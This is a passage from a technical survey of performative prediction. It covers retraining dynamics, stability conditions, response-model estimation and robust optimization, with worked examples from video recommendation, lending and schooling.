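| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 | −2 | Same direction, growing |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 | 0.4 | Alternating direction, growing |

With $a = 0.25$, the third retrained model is within about 0.02 of the stable point, and its performative risk is $-0.882$, compared with $-0.889$ at the stable point. A team would see the updates shrink each round and could reasonably retrain less often.

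With $a = 1.5$, promotion builds so much audience that each round justifies even more promotion. The platform might not notice a problem, because its risk keeps falling, from 0 to $-2$, $-8.75$ and $-27.3$. In reality, the growth eventually reaches a limit. If the platform cannot promote the series at a strength above 10, the models go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, 10 and then stay at 10. A model that has stopped changing may therefore have settled or may have hit a limit. Checking whether its parameters are at the edge of their allowed range helps distinguish the two.

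Limits can also create several stable points. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this is possible in general. Suppose $\theta$ can range from $-10$ to 10, where a negative value means hiding the series. Then $-10$, $-2$ and 10 are all stable. A platform that starts at 0 ends at 10, while one that starts at $-3$ ends at $-10$.

With $a = -1.5$, viewers tire of what the platform promotes. The platform observes a mean of 1, deploys $\theta = 1$ and expects a risk of $-0.5$, but the actual risk is 1. Two rounds later it expects about $-1.5$ and gets 4.4. The warning signs are updates that keep reversing direction and a widening gap between expected and actual performance. If the platform can promote the series but not hide it, the models alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation service could cause the same pattern by sending everyone to a quiet road, finding it jammed, and sending everyone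 back.

### Retraining under strong feedback

Moving only part of the way to each new best fit can stop swings. With $a = -1.5$ and half steps, the models are 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406, and they converge to 0.4. Smaller steps do not stop a runaway, because with $a = 1.5$ every step still leads away from the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues analyzed a similar method, repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step down the slope of the loss in each round. In their credit simulation, it converged more slowly than full retraining when responses were weak.

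The platform can keep retraining from diverging by adding a penalty on large values, $\lambda\theta^2/2$. The best fit becomes $(1 + a\theta)/(1+\lambda)$, and retraining converges if $|a| < 1 + \lambda$. With $a = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the successive models are 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and so on, approaching 2.

Hardt studies what such penalized retraining finds when a platform predicts the viewing time of many videos. Each video $x$ has a fixed part $s(x)$, which one can think of as its quality, and the prediction adds $a$ times itself to the viewing time. Penalized retraining then converges to

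$$\frac{s(x)}{1+\lambda-a},$$

which ranks the videos by quality however strong the feedback is, as long as the penalty is large enough. The original stable point, $s(x)/(1-a)$, ranks them in reverse when $a$ is above 1. The penalized predictions are still wrong in size. With $a = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the platform predicts 2 for a video of quality 1, and viewers then watch for 4. That may be fine for ordering a list, but not for setting an interest rate.

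Hardt also proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round leads to the ranking by quality under any positive feedback. Convergence can be slow. If a click depends 90 percent on the platform's ranking and 10 percent on quality, the error is guaranteed to shrink by 10 percent per round. At that rate, reducing it to a tenth takes about 22 rounds.

These ranking results depend on all videos having the same response. Suppose one video has quality 1 and a response of 0.2, and another has quality 0.8 and a response of 0.5. Their stable predictions are $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$ and $0.8/(1-0.5) = 1.6$, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences and show that stable predictions then need not rank videos by quality. The proofs also assume that the data is unlimited and that every kind of video keeps appearing in it.

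The same mathematics describes language models that developers retrain on a mixture of human text and text from the latest model. Hardt proves that, with unlimited data, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model and the human text by the generated share of the data. If 90 percent of the text is generated, about 35 percent of the original gap remains after ten rounds. If developers instead keep all old text and add new text in the same proportions, halving the gap takes more than a thousand rounds.

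In this analysis, a model trained only on generated text neither improves nor gets worse. But real training sets are finite, so a rare word that happens not to appear in one round's text may disappear from the next model for good. Hardt cites earlier work in which repeated training on generated text made models degenerate, an effect known as model collapse. The guarantee for mixed data describes the average effect of the human text and doesn't account for this loss through sampling.

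### Randomizing over past models

Sometimes no stable model exists. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is the squared error $(z-\theta)^2$, and every outcome $z$ is 1 if $\theta$ is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher. The best fit to the data is always on the other side of 1/2, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps can occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff, such as when a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

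In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by using many models. Their version of retraining fits each new model to all the records so far. After $T$ rounds, the institution picks one of its $T$ past models at random for each case. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

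In the cutoff example, fitting to all past data produces the models 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, and so on, which approach 1/2. About half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and the best fit to such data is 1/2. The average loss approaches 0.25, whereas ordinary retraining has a loss of 1 in every round.

The proof uses regret, the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same records. For many learning methods, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, even if an opponent chooses each record after seeing the model. A population that responds to the model can't cause more regret than such an opponent could. Farina and Perdomo show that sampling noise averages out, so the mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by $T$. They assume that the loss is bounded and the learning method has low regret, but nothing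 about how people respond. For strongly convex losses, the error falls roughly as $(\log T)/T$.

Including old data also makes retraining more stable. In the video example with $a = -1.5$, fitting to all past data gives 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.39, which converges to 0.4, while fitting to the newest data alone gives wider and wider swings. But old records may be out of date if the world has also changed for other reasons.

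Randomizing has drawbacks too. Two applicants with identical files may receive different scores by chance, and the institution has to keep using models it would otherwise have retired. But Farina and Perdomo argue that the alternative, finding a single stable model, is often infeasible. They cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once $\varepsilon$ is above $\gamma/\beta$, this task belongs to a class of problems for which no one knows an efficient method.

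### Populations that respond slowly

The basic theorem assumes that people have finished responding before the next round begins. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model. If $\varepsilon$ limits the effect of each, they prove that retraining converges when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

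One of the paper's examples shows why the condition is stricter than before. In it, the new outcome equals 1, plus $\varepsilon$ times the previous outcome, plus $\varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, raising $\theta$ by 1 and keeping it there adds 0.6 to the outcome in the first round. Part of that increase carries over to the next round, which adds another 0.6, and the total increase eventually reaches $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. A company that measured the response after only one round would find 0.6 and consider retraining safe, but with repeated retraining the changes in the model would grow by a factor of 1.2 each round.

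Retraining can be more stable under a different kind of delay, in which viewing time moves only part of the way toward its final response each round. This has the same effect as taking smaller steps, so it can reduce swings, but it can also lead the platform to stop retraining too early. With $a = 0.25$ and a tenth of the distance covered per round, the first model is 1 and the next is 1.025. A team that stops retraining when the change is below 0.05 would stop there, although the stable point is 1.33.

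Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who respond gradually, and groups of applicants who learn about a new model one, two or three rounds late. Retraining converged quickly when applicants responded weakly, but the models went through repeating cycles when they responded strongly. These cycles had not appeared in the simulation without memory.

Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models. In that setting, they guarantee only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose. The guarantee does not cover the different data that another model would have led to.

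### Several learners

Applicants usually deal with more than one bank, and each bank's model affects the data of the others. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, describe this interaction between learners with a matrix $\Gamma$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is an upper limit on how far learner $i$'s best fit moves when learner $j$'s model changes by one unit. If all learners retrain at once, their models converge when the spectral radius of $\Gamma$ is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix stretches or shrinks a typical vector in the long run.

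Suppose that each of two banks moves its own best fit by 0.5 and the other's by 0.6:

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If one bank kept its model fixed, the other bank's model would settle, because its own influence, 0.5, is below 1. But if both banks retrain as in the video example, their models go 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on without settling, because the spectral radius of the matrix is 1.1, which is above 1. A bank that tests only its own influence would miss this problem.

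The spectral radius depends on whether influence travels in a loop. If the first bank affected the second but not the reverse, the spectral radius would be 0.5 however strong that effect was. An earlier measure by Narang and colleagues combines all the effects into a single number and does not capture this distinction. For four learners in a ring, each affecting only the next with strength 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8, which guarantees convergence, but the earlier measure is 1.6, which is too high to guarantee it.

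Mahrous and Di Pietro also construct cases with a spectral radius above 1 in which no learning method can avoid a steadily growing total loss. Their proof covers a limited number of rounds (only five when the spectral radius is 1.1) and uses very noisy data, so other systems above the threshold may be learnable. The entries of $\Gamma$ are hard to estimate because a recession can change every bank's model and data at the same time. The support for the threshold comes from proofs and simulations.

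The randomized method also works for several learners, however strongly they affect one another. The stable mixture is then over sets of models that the learners used in the same round, so to reproduce it, all the banks would have to use their models from the same randomly chosen past round. Competitors may be unwilling or forbidden to coordinate in this way.

### Neural networks

The basic theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead treats the loss as a function of the predictions. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when the prediction depends on the parameters in a complicated way. It is also more realistic to assume that people respond to predictions rather than to parameters, since two networks with different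 parameters can give everyone the same score.

Their condition for convergence is

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves as the prediction changes, and $M$ is the loss's steepest slope. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ now compares changes in predictions with changes in the data, and $C$ limits how much rarer any kind of case can become after deployment. The chi-squared divergence measures changes in the data, and it is infinite if one model leads to records that could never occur under another. The result therefore covers people who shift between existing kinds of behavior, but not people who start doing something new. If the available networks cannot represent every average of two prediction rules, retraining is guaranteed only to get near a stable point.

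Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on real data with a simulated response, modeled on social media users who edit a rejected post and resubmit it. Each record the classifier rejects gets new values for the features a person could easily change. Neural networks reached stable points in these tests. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network in every round, which ordinary training cannot ensure.

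### How good a stable point is

Retraining can converge to a model that is much worse than the best one. For strongly convex losses, Perdomo and colleagues limit the distance between a stable point and a performative optimum:

$$\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} - \theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a record. If the platform can promote its series at any strength from 0 to 10, then $L_z = 10$, and for $a = 0.25$ the limit is 5. The actual distance is 2/3.

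At $a = 0.75$ the theorem still guarantees convergence, and retraining settles at $\theta = 4$ with a risk of $-8$. The best choice is $\theta = 10$, with a risk of $-35$. Promotion makes the audience grow so fast that more promotion always lowers the risk, but retraining does not account for this effect.

Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that a stable solution can have the highest performative risk. This happens in the video example if the series has no audience of its own, so that the mean of $z$ is $0.75\theta$ instead of $1 + 0.75\theta$. Starting from $\theta = 1$, retraining gives 0.75, 0.5625 and so on down to 0, so the platform gradually gives up on a series that it could have made popular. The performative risk is $-0.25\theta^2$, which rises in every round and is highest at the stable point.

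Average loss can also stay stable while one group's loss grows, so some versions of retraining protect small groups, penalize unfairness or guard against a range of possible responses.

### Error coverage at a stable point

People who rely on a stable model can use conformal prediction to estimate how far off its predictions may be. The method gives a range of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. In the simplest version, an analyst applies the model to records not used to train it and makes the range wide enough to cover 90 percent of the errors. This works if future cases resemble those records, but they won't if deploying the model changes those cases.

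Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, solve this by changing the order of the work. The bank first retrains until its model is close to a stable point. It then deploys that model without further changes, collects fresh records and uses them to set the width of the range. If the model is at a distance $d$ from the stable one, the coverage at the stable point is at least

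$$1 - \alpha - L\,d,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate and $L$ is the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. With a target of 90 percent, $L = 0.5$ and $d = 0.04$, the guarantee is 88 percent.

Retraining in a feedback loop requires a larger sample, because a small error in estimating the data can become up to $1/(1-L)$ times as large at the stable point. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting this growth takes about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as many records, which is 4 times at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times at $L = 0.9$. In simulations, the number of records needed was roughly $107/(1-L)^2 + 97$. By that formula, going from no response to $L = 0.5$ raises the requirement from 204 records to 525. This is 2.6 times as many rather than 4, because 97 of the records are needed regardless of the response.

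In lending, $L$ depends on how much a loan changes the chance of default and how many people score near the approval cutoff. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores above the cutoff, and receiving a loan changes the chance of default by 10 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $L$ is 0.1. If they are five times as dense near the cutoff, moving it slightly affects five times as many people, and $L$ is 0.5.

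When $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the target coverage for every possible population unless it sometimes gives the useless answer that any outcome is possible. More data would not change this. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the effect of predictions on decisions instead. Their proof concerns the worst case, so a particular bank facing a strong response might still get useful ranges.

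In a semi-synthetic test on credit data, the coverage of ranges based on records from before deployment fell well below 90 percent as applicants manipulated their data more. The method that used retraining and fresh records kept coverage close to 90 percent, but its ranges became markedly wider. The guarantee is also only an average over the whole population. A bank could cover 95 percent of outcomes in a group that makes up four fifths of its applicants, cover only 70 percent in the remaining fifth, and still meet its 90 percent target.

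## Training against a model of the response

Retraining treats the newest data as fixed, so it can stop at a stable point even when a better model exists. To reach the performative optimum, a platform has to predict how its next model will change the data. It can fit a model of the response to data from earlier deployments, or it can try many models and compare the results.

### The two parts of the gradient

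The gradient of the performative risk is its slope in each parameter. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write it as a sum of two terms:

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)]}_{\text{response term}},$$

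where $p_\theta(z)$ is the likelihood of the record $z$ once model $\theta$ is in use. The direct term is the change in loss if the model changes and the data do not. The response term weights each record's loss by how much more or less common that record would become. Current records are enough to estimate the direct term, but they don't show how $p_\theta$ would change under another model.

In the video example, the direct term is $\theta - (1 + a\theta)$ and the response term is $-a\theta$. With $a = 0.25$, the direct term is zero at the stable point, $\theta = 4/3$, but the response term is $-1/3$, so promoting a little more would still lower the risk. At the optimum, $\theta = 2$, the terms are 0.5 and $-0.5$, so they cancel.

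Following the slope downhill is sure to reach the optimum only if the performative risk is convex, meaning it never curves downward. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex when $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, which is half the limit for retraining. They also assume that a fixed model does no worse on the data from an average of two deployed models than on a mixture of the two models' data. In the video example, the limit is $a = 0.5$. Above it, the performative risk curves downward and the best choice lies at the edge of the allowed range, as in the earlier case where $a = 0.75$.

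This limit is a worst case. If viewers tire of promotion, so that $a$ is negative, the performative risk in the video example is convex no matter how strongly they respond. Miller and colleagues give another example, in which forecasting a large election margin discourages people from voting. If the true margin shifts linearly with the model's parameters, the prediction error is also linear in them, so the average squared error is convex no matter how strong the effect is.

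### Performative gradient descent

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate both terms from a series of deployments. They assume that the data have a density of known form, such as a normal distribution with fixed variance, and that only some summary $f(\theta)$, such as the mean, depends on the model in an unknown way. The method first takes several ordinary gradient steps, using the direct term alone, and records each model and the resulting mean. From then on, each round has four steps:

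1. Deploy the current model, collect records and estimate their mean.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over these records to get the direct term.
3. Compare recent changes in the mean with recent changes in the model to estimate the slope of $f$, and calculate the response term from it.
4. Move the model against the sum of the two terms.

Suppose the platform starts at 0 with a step size of 1 and unlimited data. The first step uses only the direct term and gives $\theta = 1$. The mean rises from 1 to 1.25, so the estimated slope is 0.25. The gradient at $\theta = 1$ is then $-0.25 - 0.25 = -0.5$. The next models are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Without the response term, the same steps would give 1.25 and 1.3125, as in ordinary retraining.

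The method needs at least as many earlier changes to the model as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues consider this feasible because many systems are updated every few days, but a model with 1,000 parameters that is updated every three days would need more than eight years before its first corrected step. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite a later argument by Izzo's group that people usually react to a few summary statistics of a model's behavior, so there would be fewer directions to measure.

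The step size is also a compromise, because large steps hide curvature in the response and small steps produce changes in the mean that are hard to tell from noise. The convergence theorem covers one parameter, normally distributed data and a convex performative risk. It guarantees that the slope of this risk becomes small, down to a level set by the error in measuring the mean. Progress stops after a number of rounds proportional to $\delta^{-4/5}$, where $\delta$ is the largest such error, so reducing $\delta$ tenfold allows about six times as many useful rounds.

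All the experiments use synthetic data. In one, a seller sets prices between 0 and 5 for five goods, and demand for each good falls as its price rises. Retraining treats demand as fixed, so it sets every price to 5 and stays there, while performative gradient descent finds the prices that bring in the most revenue. For example, if demand for a good is 6 minus its price, a price of 5 brings in 5 and a price of 3 brings in 9. The gain was smaller in a simulated spam filter, where performative gradient descent had a loss about 9 percent lower than repeated gradient descent.

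Slow responses cause a further problem. If viewers cover only a tenth of the distance to their final response in the first round, the platform measures 0.025 instead of 0.25 and calculates an optimum of about 1.05 instead of 2. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the method to data that depend on the population's previous state as well as on the current model, and proves that this version also converges.

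### The two-stage method

Miller and colleagues separate learning about the response from choosing the model. Their method assumes a location family, $z = z_0 + A\theta$, with an unknown response matrix $A$. In the first stage, the institution deploys $n$ models with randomly drawn parameters, observes a record from each, and estimates $A$ by least squares. It also collects $n$ records under the model $\theta = 0$, which show the data without any response. In the second stage it deploys nothing. It shifts each of these base records by the estimated response and looks for

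$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(z_j + \hat A\theta;\,\theta).$$

The random draws vary the model in every direction, which is necessary to estimate all of $A$. With unlimited data, two deployments are enough in the video example, so the platform can set $\theta = 2$ on its third.

If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the records and the model both have about $d$ dimensions, the method needs on the order of $d/\Delta$ records to get within $\Delta$ of the lowest risk. General search methods that don't model the response need about $d^2/\Delta^2$. For $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, that is 1,000 records versus 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

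In a semi-synthetic credit test, the two-stage method settled after a few thousand records, while a search without a response model had not settled after a million. The two-stage method also remained accurate when the response was far stronger than the convexity theorem allows. However, the test favored the two-stage method because the simulated applicants shifted their features by exactly $\varepsilon\theta$, as the method assumes.

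### Plug-in optimization

Real applicants will not follow any formula exactly. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) studies how much a wrong formula worsens the result. It generalizes the two-stage method to any family of response models $D_\beta$ with an unknown parameter $\beta$. The institution first deploys varied models to real people and fits $\beta$ to the resulting records. It then minimizes the performative risk that the fitted response model predicts, without further deployment.

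In one such family, applicants know the approval cutoff and can each raise their score by at most $\beta$. Everyone within $\beta$ below the cutoff moves up to it, so the bank can estimate $\beta$ from the share of applicants who score exactly at the cutoff. If 12 percent now score there, and 12 percent used to score within 0.05 below it, then $\beta$ is 0.05. In another family, a share $\beta$ of outcomes become whatever the model predicts.

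The main result splits the cost of using a fitted response model into two errors:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathrm{PR}(\theta) \le 2\,(\text{misspecification error} + \text{statistical error}).$$

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk predicted by the family's best-fitting member. The statistical error comes from estimating $\beta$ with limited data. The factor of 2 arises because the predicted risk may be too low at the chosen model and too high at the true optimum.

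For the plug-in method, more data reduce only the statistical error, which falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ under regularity conditions. Lin and Zrnic compare this with a search method that assumes no formula, whose error falls as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Cutting the plug-in method's statistical error to a tenth takes 100 times as many records, while the same cut in the search method's error takes a million times as many with five parameters.

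A wrong formula for the response can still be useful. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability $0.5 + \mu\theta + \eta\theta^2$ when the prediction is $\theta$, but the learner assumes $0.5 + \beta\theta$. Take $\mu = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$. With unlimited data from predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner estimates $\beta = 0.325$ and predicts 0.96. The average squared error is 0.117, close to the lowest possible value of 0.100 and well below the 0.194 at the stable point.

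In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the plug-in method quickly came close to the optimum when the formula was right and settled at a somewhat higher risk when the formula was wrong. Lin and Zrnic warn that a formula can be too coarse to represent some demographic groups. A bank that used a single $\beta$ for all applicants, for instance, would assume that people who can't afford to improve their files respond as much as those who can.

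### When the response estimate is wrong

A modest error in estimating the response can make the calculated optimum worse than the stable point. Suppose the true response is $a = 0.25$, and the platform estimates it as $\hat a$ and deploys the optimum for that estimate, $1/(1-2\hat a)$.

| Estimated response $\hat a$ | Model deployed | Risk expected | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.25 | −0.625 | −0.859 |
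| 0.20 | 1.67 | −0.833 | −0.972 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −0.938 |
| 0.40 | 5 | −2.5 | 1.25 |

The stable point has a risk of $-0.889$, and the calculated optimum has a lower risk only if the estimate $\hat a$ is between 0.125 and 0.3125. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because the calculated optimum grows rapidly as $\hat a$ approaches 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the predicted risk keeps falling as promotion increases, so the platform would promote as much as it is allowed. If the maximum is 10, the true risk is 15.

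Sampling noise alone can cause such an error. In the earlier experiment with 1,000 viewers per group and models that differ by 1, the platform has about an 8 percent chance of overestimating the response so much that retraining would have worked better, even if it already knows what the mean is without promotion. With 10,000 viewers per group, the chance is negligible. More viewers would not remove errors caused by drift, so a platform may prefer to train for a range of possible responses.

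Moving gradually toward the calculated optimum also helps. A platform that believes $\hat a = 0.4$ could first go from 4/3 to 2, expecting a mean of 1.8. It would see 1.5 instead and could correct its estimate before going further.

### Search by trial deployment

An institution that does not trust any formula can search for the optimum by measuring the performative risk directly. In the simplest version, it deploys two models on either side of the current one, compares their losses and moves toward the better one. Around $\theta = 1$ in the video example, the risk is $-0.6975$ at 0.9 and $-0.7975$ at 1.1. The slope between them is $-0.5$, which is the full gradient, and finding it requires no estimate of $a$. However, the search relies on convexity and needs many deployments when the model has many parameters.

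If the performative risk isn't convex, small local steps may lead to a poor model, and the search has to cover the whole range. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, reduce the number of trials by using all the records from each deployment. After deploying $\varphi$, the institution can calculate how any other model $\theta$ would do on the same records. The true performative risk of $\theta$ can differ from this figure only as far as the data would shift:

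$$\left|\mathrm{PR}(\theta) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\right| \le L_z\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \varphi\rVert.$$

This gives every untried model a lower and an upper limit on its risk. The institution discards a model if its lower limit is above the smallest upper limit found so far. It then tests a spread of the remaining models and repeats the process with more data and finer spacing.

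Suppose the platform can choose any $\theta$ from 0 to 10 and knows that $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The constant $L_z$ is then 10. Deploying $\theta = 0$ gives a mean of 1 and a risk of 0. The lower limit on risk is above 0 for every model with $\theta > 7$, so this one deployment rules them all out. Deploying $\theta = 2$ next leaves only the range from about 0.3 to 6. But the calculation requires an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and past deployments can only establish a lower limit.

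Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the cost of the search by its regret, which here is the total excess of the deployed models' performative risk over that of the optimum. After $T$ deployments, it grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how many clearly different models are nearly optimal, and is at most the number of parameters. If people don't respond at all, only $\sqrt{T}$ remains. If they do and $d$ is 10, halving the average regret can take about 4,000 times as many deployments. For location families, a variant that estimates the response matrix while searching needs only about four times as many, and it does not require a convex performative risk.

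### Trials on real people

All these methods deploy models that the institution expects to be worse than the best one. A bank that tries out randomly drawn credit models will reject some people who would have repaid and lend to others who will default. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that collecting such data can be very expensive or even unethical.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, argue that a search method should be judged by the losses of everyone it affects during the search, as well as by the quality of its final model. They therefore count regret per person, so a poor model used on a million people counts a thousand times as much as the same model used on a thousand.

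Their method covers some cases in which the performative risk is not convex in the model's parameters but is convex in the parameters of the resulting data. An outer search chooses which data distribution to aim for, and an inner search looks for a model that produces it. Total regret grows roughly as $N^{5/6}$ in the number of people $N$, so the average excess loss per person falls toward zero, but halving it takes about 64 times as many people.

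Jagadeesan and colleagues reduce the harm by discarding poor models without deploying them. In the example above, trying $\theta = 0$ was 1 worse for the platform than the optimum, but it removed the need to try $\theta = 7$, which would have been 6.25 worse. Their algorithm may still deploy a model already known to be poor if the resulting data would help evaluate nearby models. The two-stage and plug-in methods experiment only in the first stage, but the random models they deploy there can be very bad.

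These answers limit the total or average loss. An applicant judged by a bad model early in the search gains nothing from the better one that follows. The regret also measures the institution's loss, which may leave out much of the harm to that applicant. A bank could restrict its trials to models close to the current one, but its estimate of the response would then be noisier.

### When the optimum is worth the trouble

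For a weak response, the gain may be too small to justify experiments. In the video example with $a$ between 0 and 0.5, the stable point's risk exceeds the optimum's by

$$\frac{a^2}{2(1-2a)(1-a)^2}.$$

This is 0.0015 at $a = 0.05$, 0.11 at $a = 0.25$ and 1.11 at $a = 0.4$. But the gap is not always small when the sensitivity is small. In Miller and colleagues' credit simulation, the methods that aimed at the optimum were clearly more accurate than retraining even under a weak response.

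The gap can also be large when the stable model looks accurate. In another of their examples, higher predictions make outcomes more variable without changing the mean. Suppose the mean is 2, the standard deviation equals the prediction $\theta$, and the loss is half the squared error. The stable model predicts 2, which is right on average, and has a risk of 2. The optimum predicts 1, which halves the standard deviation and lowers the risk to 1.

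Kehrenberg and colleagues see advantages in stability, since retraining is simple and an institution can check whether it has reached a stable point. They recommend choosing a method by the kind of access an institution has to the response: records from real deployments, which are hard to obtain, records from a simulator, which are easy to obtain, or a mathematical model. In their view, repeated retraining is practical only when records are easy to obtain, because it can take many rounds. But an institution with a simulator good enough for this could also use it to look for the optimum.

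The task is easier under pure outcome performativity, in which a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. With yes-or-no predictions, a school then needs to know only each kind of student's chance of graduating after a favorable prediction and after an unfavorable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the school may not be able to learn both chances from a single model's records, because that model gives all students of the same kind the same prediction.

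Even if a school knows how likely students are to graduate under each prediction, it has to decide whether it wants accurate predictions or more graduates. Suppose some students graduate with probability 0.6 if the model predicts success, and 0.8 if it predicts failure and the school helps them. Predicting success is right 60 percent of the time, and predicting failure is right only 20 percent of the time. The model with the fewest errors therefore predicts success, and these students don't get help.

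Miller and colleagues suggest adding to the loss a penalty for undesirable properties of the data, such as a high average default rate. The penalty has no effect on retraining, because it depends on the records and not directly on the model's parameters. If the video platform wants to keep average viewing time near 1.2, it can add to the loss 4 times the squared difference between the mean and 1.2. The optimum then moves from 2 to 1.4, while retraining still ends at 4/3.

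## Training for a range of possible responses

A platform that overestimates how strongly its viewers respond can do worse than if it had simply retrained. It can reduce this danger by choosing a model that does tolerably well under every response it considers plausible, but its risk will be somewhat higher if the original estimate was right.

### The robust performative optimum

Xue and Sun start from a nominal distribution map $D$, which is the institution's best guess about the response, and surround it with a set of alternatives:

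$$\mathcal{U} = \{\tilde D : \mathrm{KL}(\tilde D(\theta)\,\|\,D(\theta)) \le \rho \ \text{ for every } \theta\},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The robust risk of a model is its highest performative risk under any map in the set:

$$\mathrm{RR}(\theta) = \max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \tilde D(\theta)).$$

The robust performative optimum is the model with the lowest robust risk. If the data that actually result from deploying a model lie within the radius $\rho$ of the predicted data, the model's true risk cannot exceed its robust risk. This condition needs to hold only for the model that the institution deploys.

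In the video example, suppose that viewing times are normally distributed with variance 1 and that the platform estimates $a = 0.25$. The divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their means, so a radius of $\rho = 0.08$ allows the mean to be off by $\sqrt{2 \times 0.08} = 0.4$. For a platform that promotes its series, the worst case is a mean 0.4 below the prediction. This adds $0.4\,|\theta|$ to the risk, so for positive $\theta$

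$$\mathrm{RR}(\theta) = -(1 + 0.25\,\theta)\,\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 + 0.4\,\theta = -0.6\,\theta + 0.25\,\theta^2.$$

The derivative is zero at $\theta = 1.2$, whereas the ordinary optimum is $\theta = 2$. If $a = 0.25$ is right, the robust model has a risk of $-0.84$ and the ordinary one $-1$. If viewers do not respond at all, the robust model has a risk of $-0.48$ and the ordinary one $0$.

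The guarantee covers this second case. At $\theta = 1.2$ the platform predicts a mean of 1.3, and without any response the mean is 1. The divergence is $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$, which is inside the radius, and the true risk of $-0.48$ is lower than the robust risk of $-0.36$. At $\theta = 2$ the predicted mean is 1.5 and the divergence is 0.125, which is outside the radius. The true risk without a response is then 0, which is higher than the robust risk of $-0.2$.

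Ordinary retraining would eventually reach a lower risk than the robust model in both cases. It would settle at 4/3 with a risk of $-0.889$ if $a = 0.25$, and at 1 with a risk of $-0.5$ if nobody responds. But retraining requires deploying several models to learn which case holds, whereas the robust model is designed for a single deployment.

Robustness helps more when the estimate is too high. If the platform estimates $a = 0.4$ when the truth is 0.25, the same radius of 0.08 lowers its choice from 5 to 3 and its true risk from 1.25 to $-0.75$. However, if the estimate is 0.5 or more, the platform promotes as much as it can even with the robust method. An error in $a$ shifts the mean in proportion to $\theta$, but a fixed radius allows for the same shift of 0.4 at every $\theta$, so it gives too little protection for the most aggressive models.

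### Computing the robust optimum

The robust risk is a maximum over infinitely many distributions. Xue and Sun use a known duality result to replace it with a minimum over one extra number, $\mu$ (mu):

$$\mathrm{RR}(\theta) = \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \Big\{\mu \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\mu}\big] + \mu\rho\Big\}.$$

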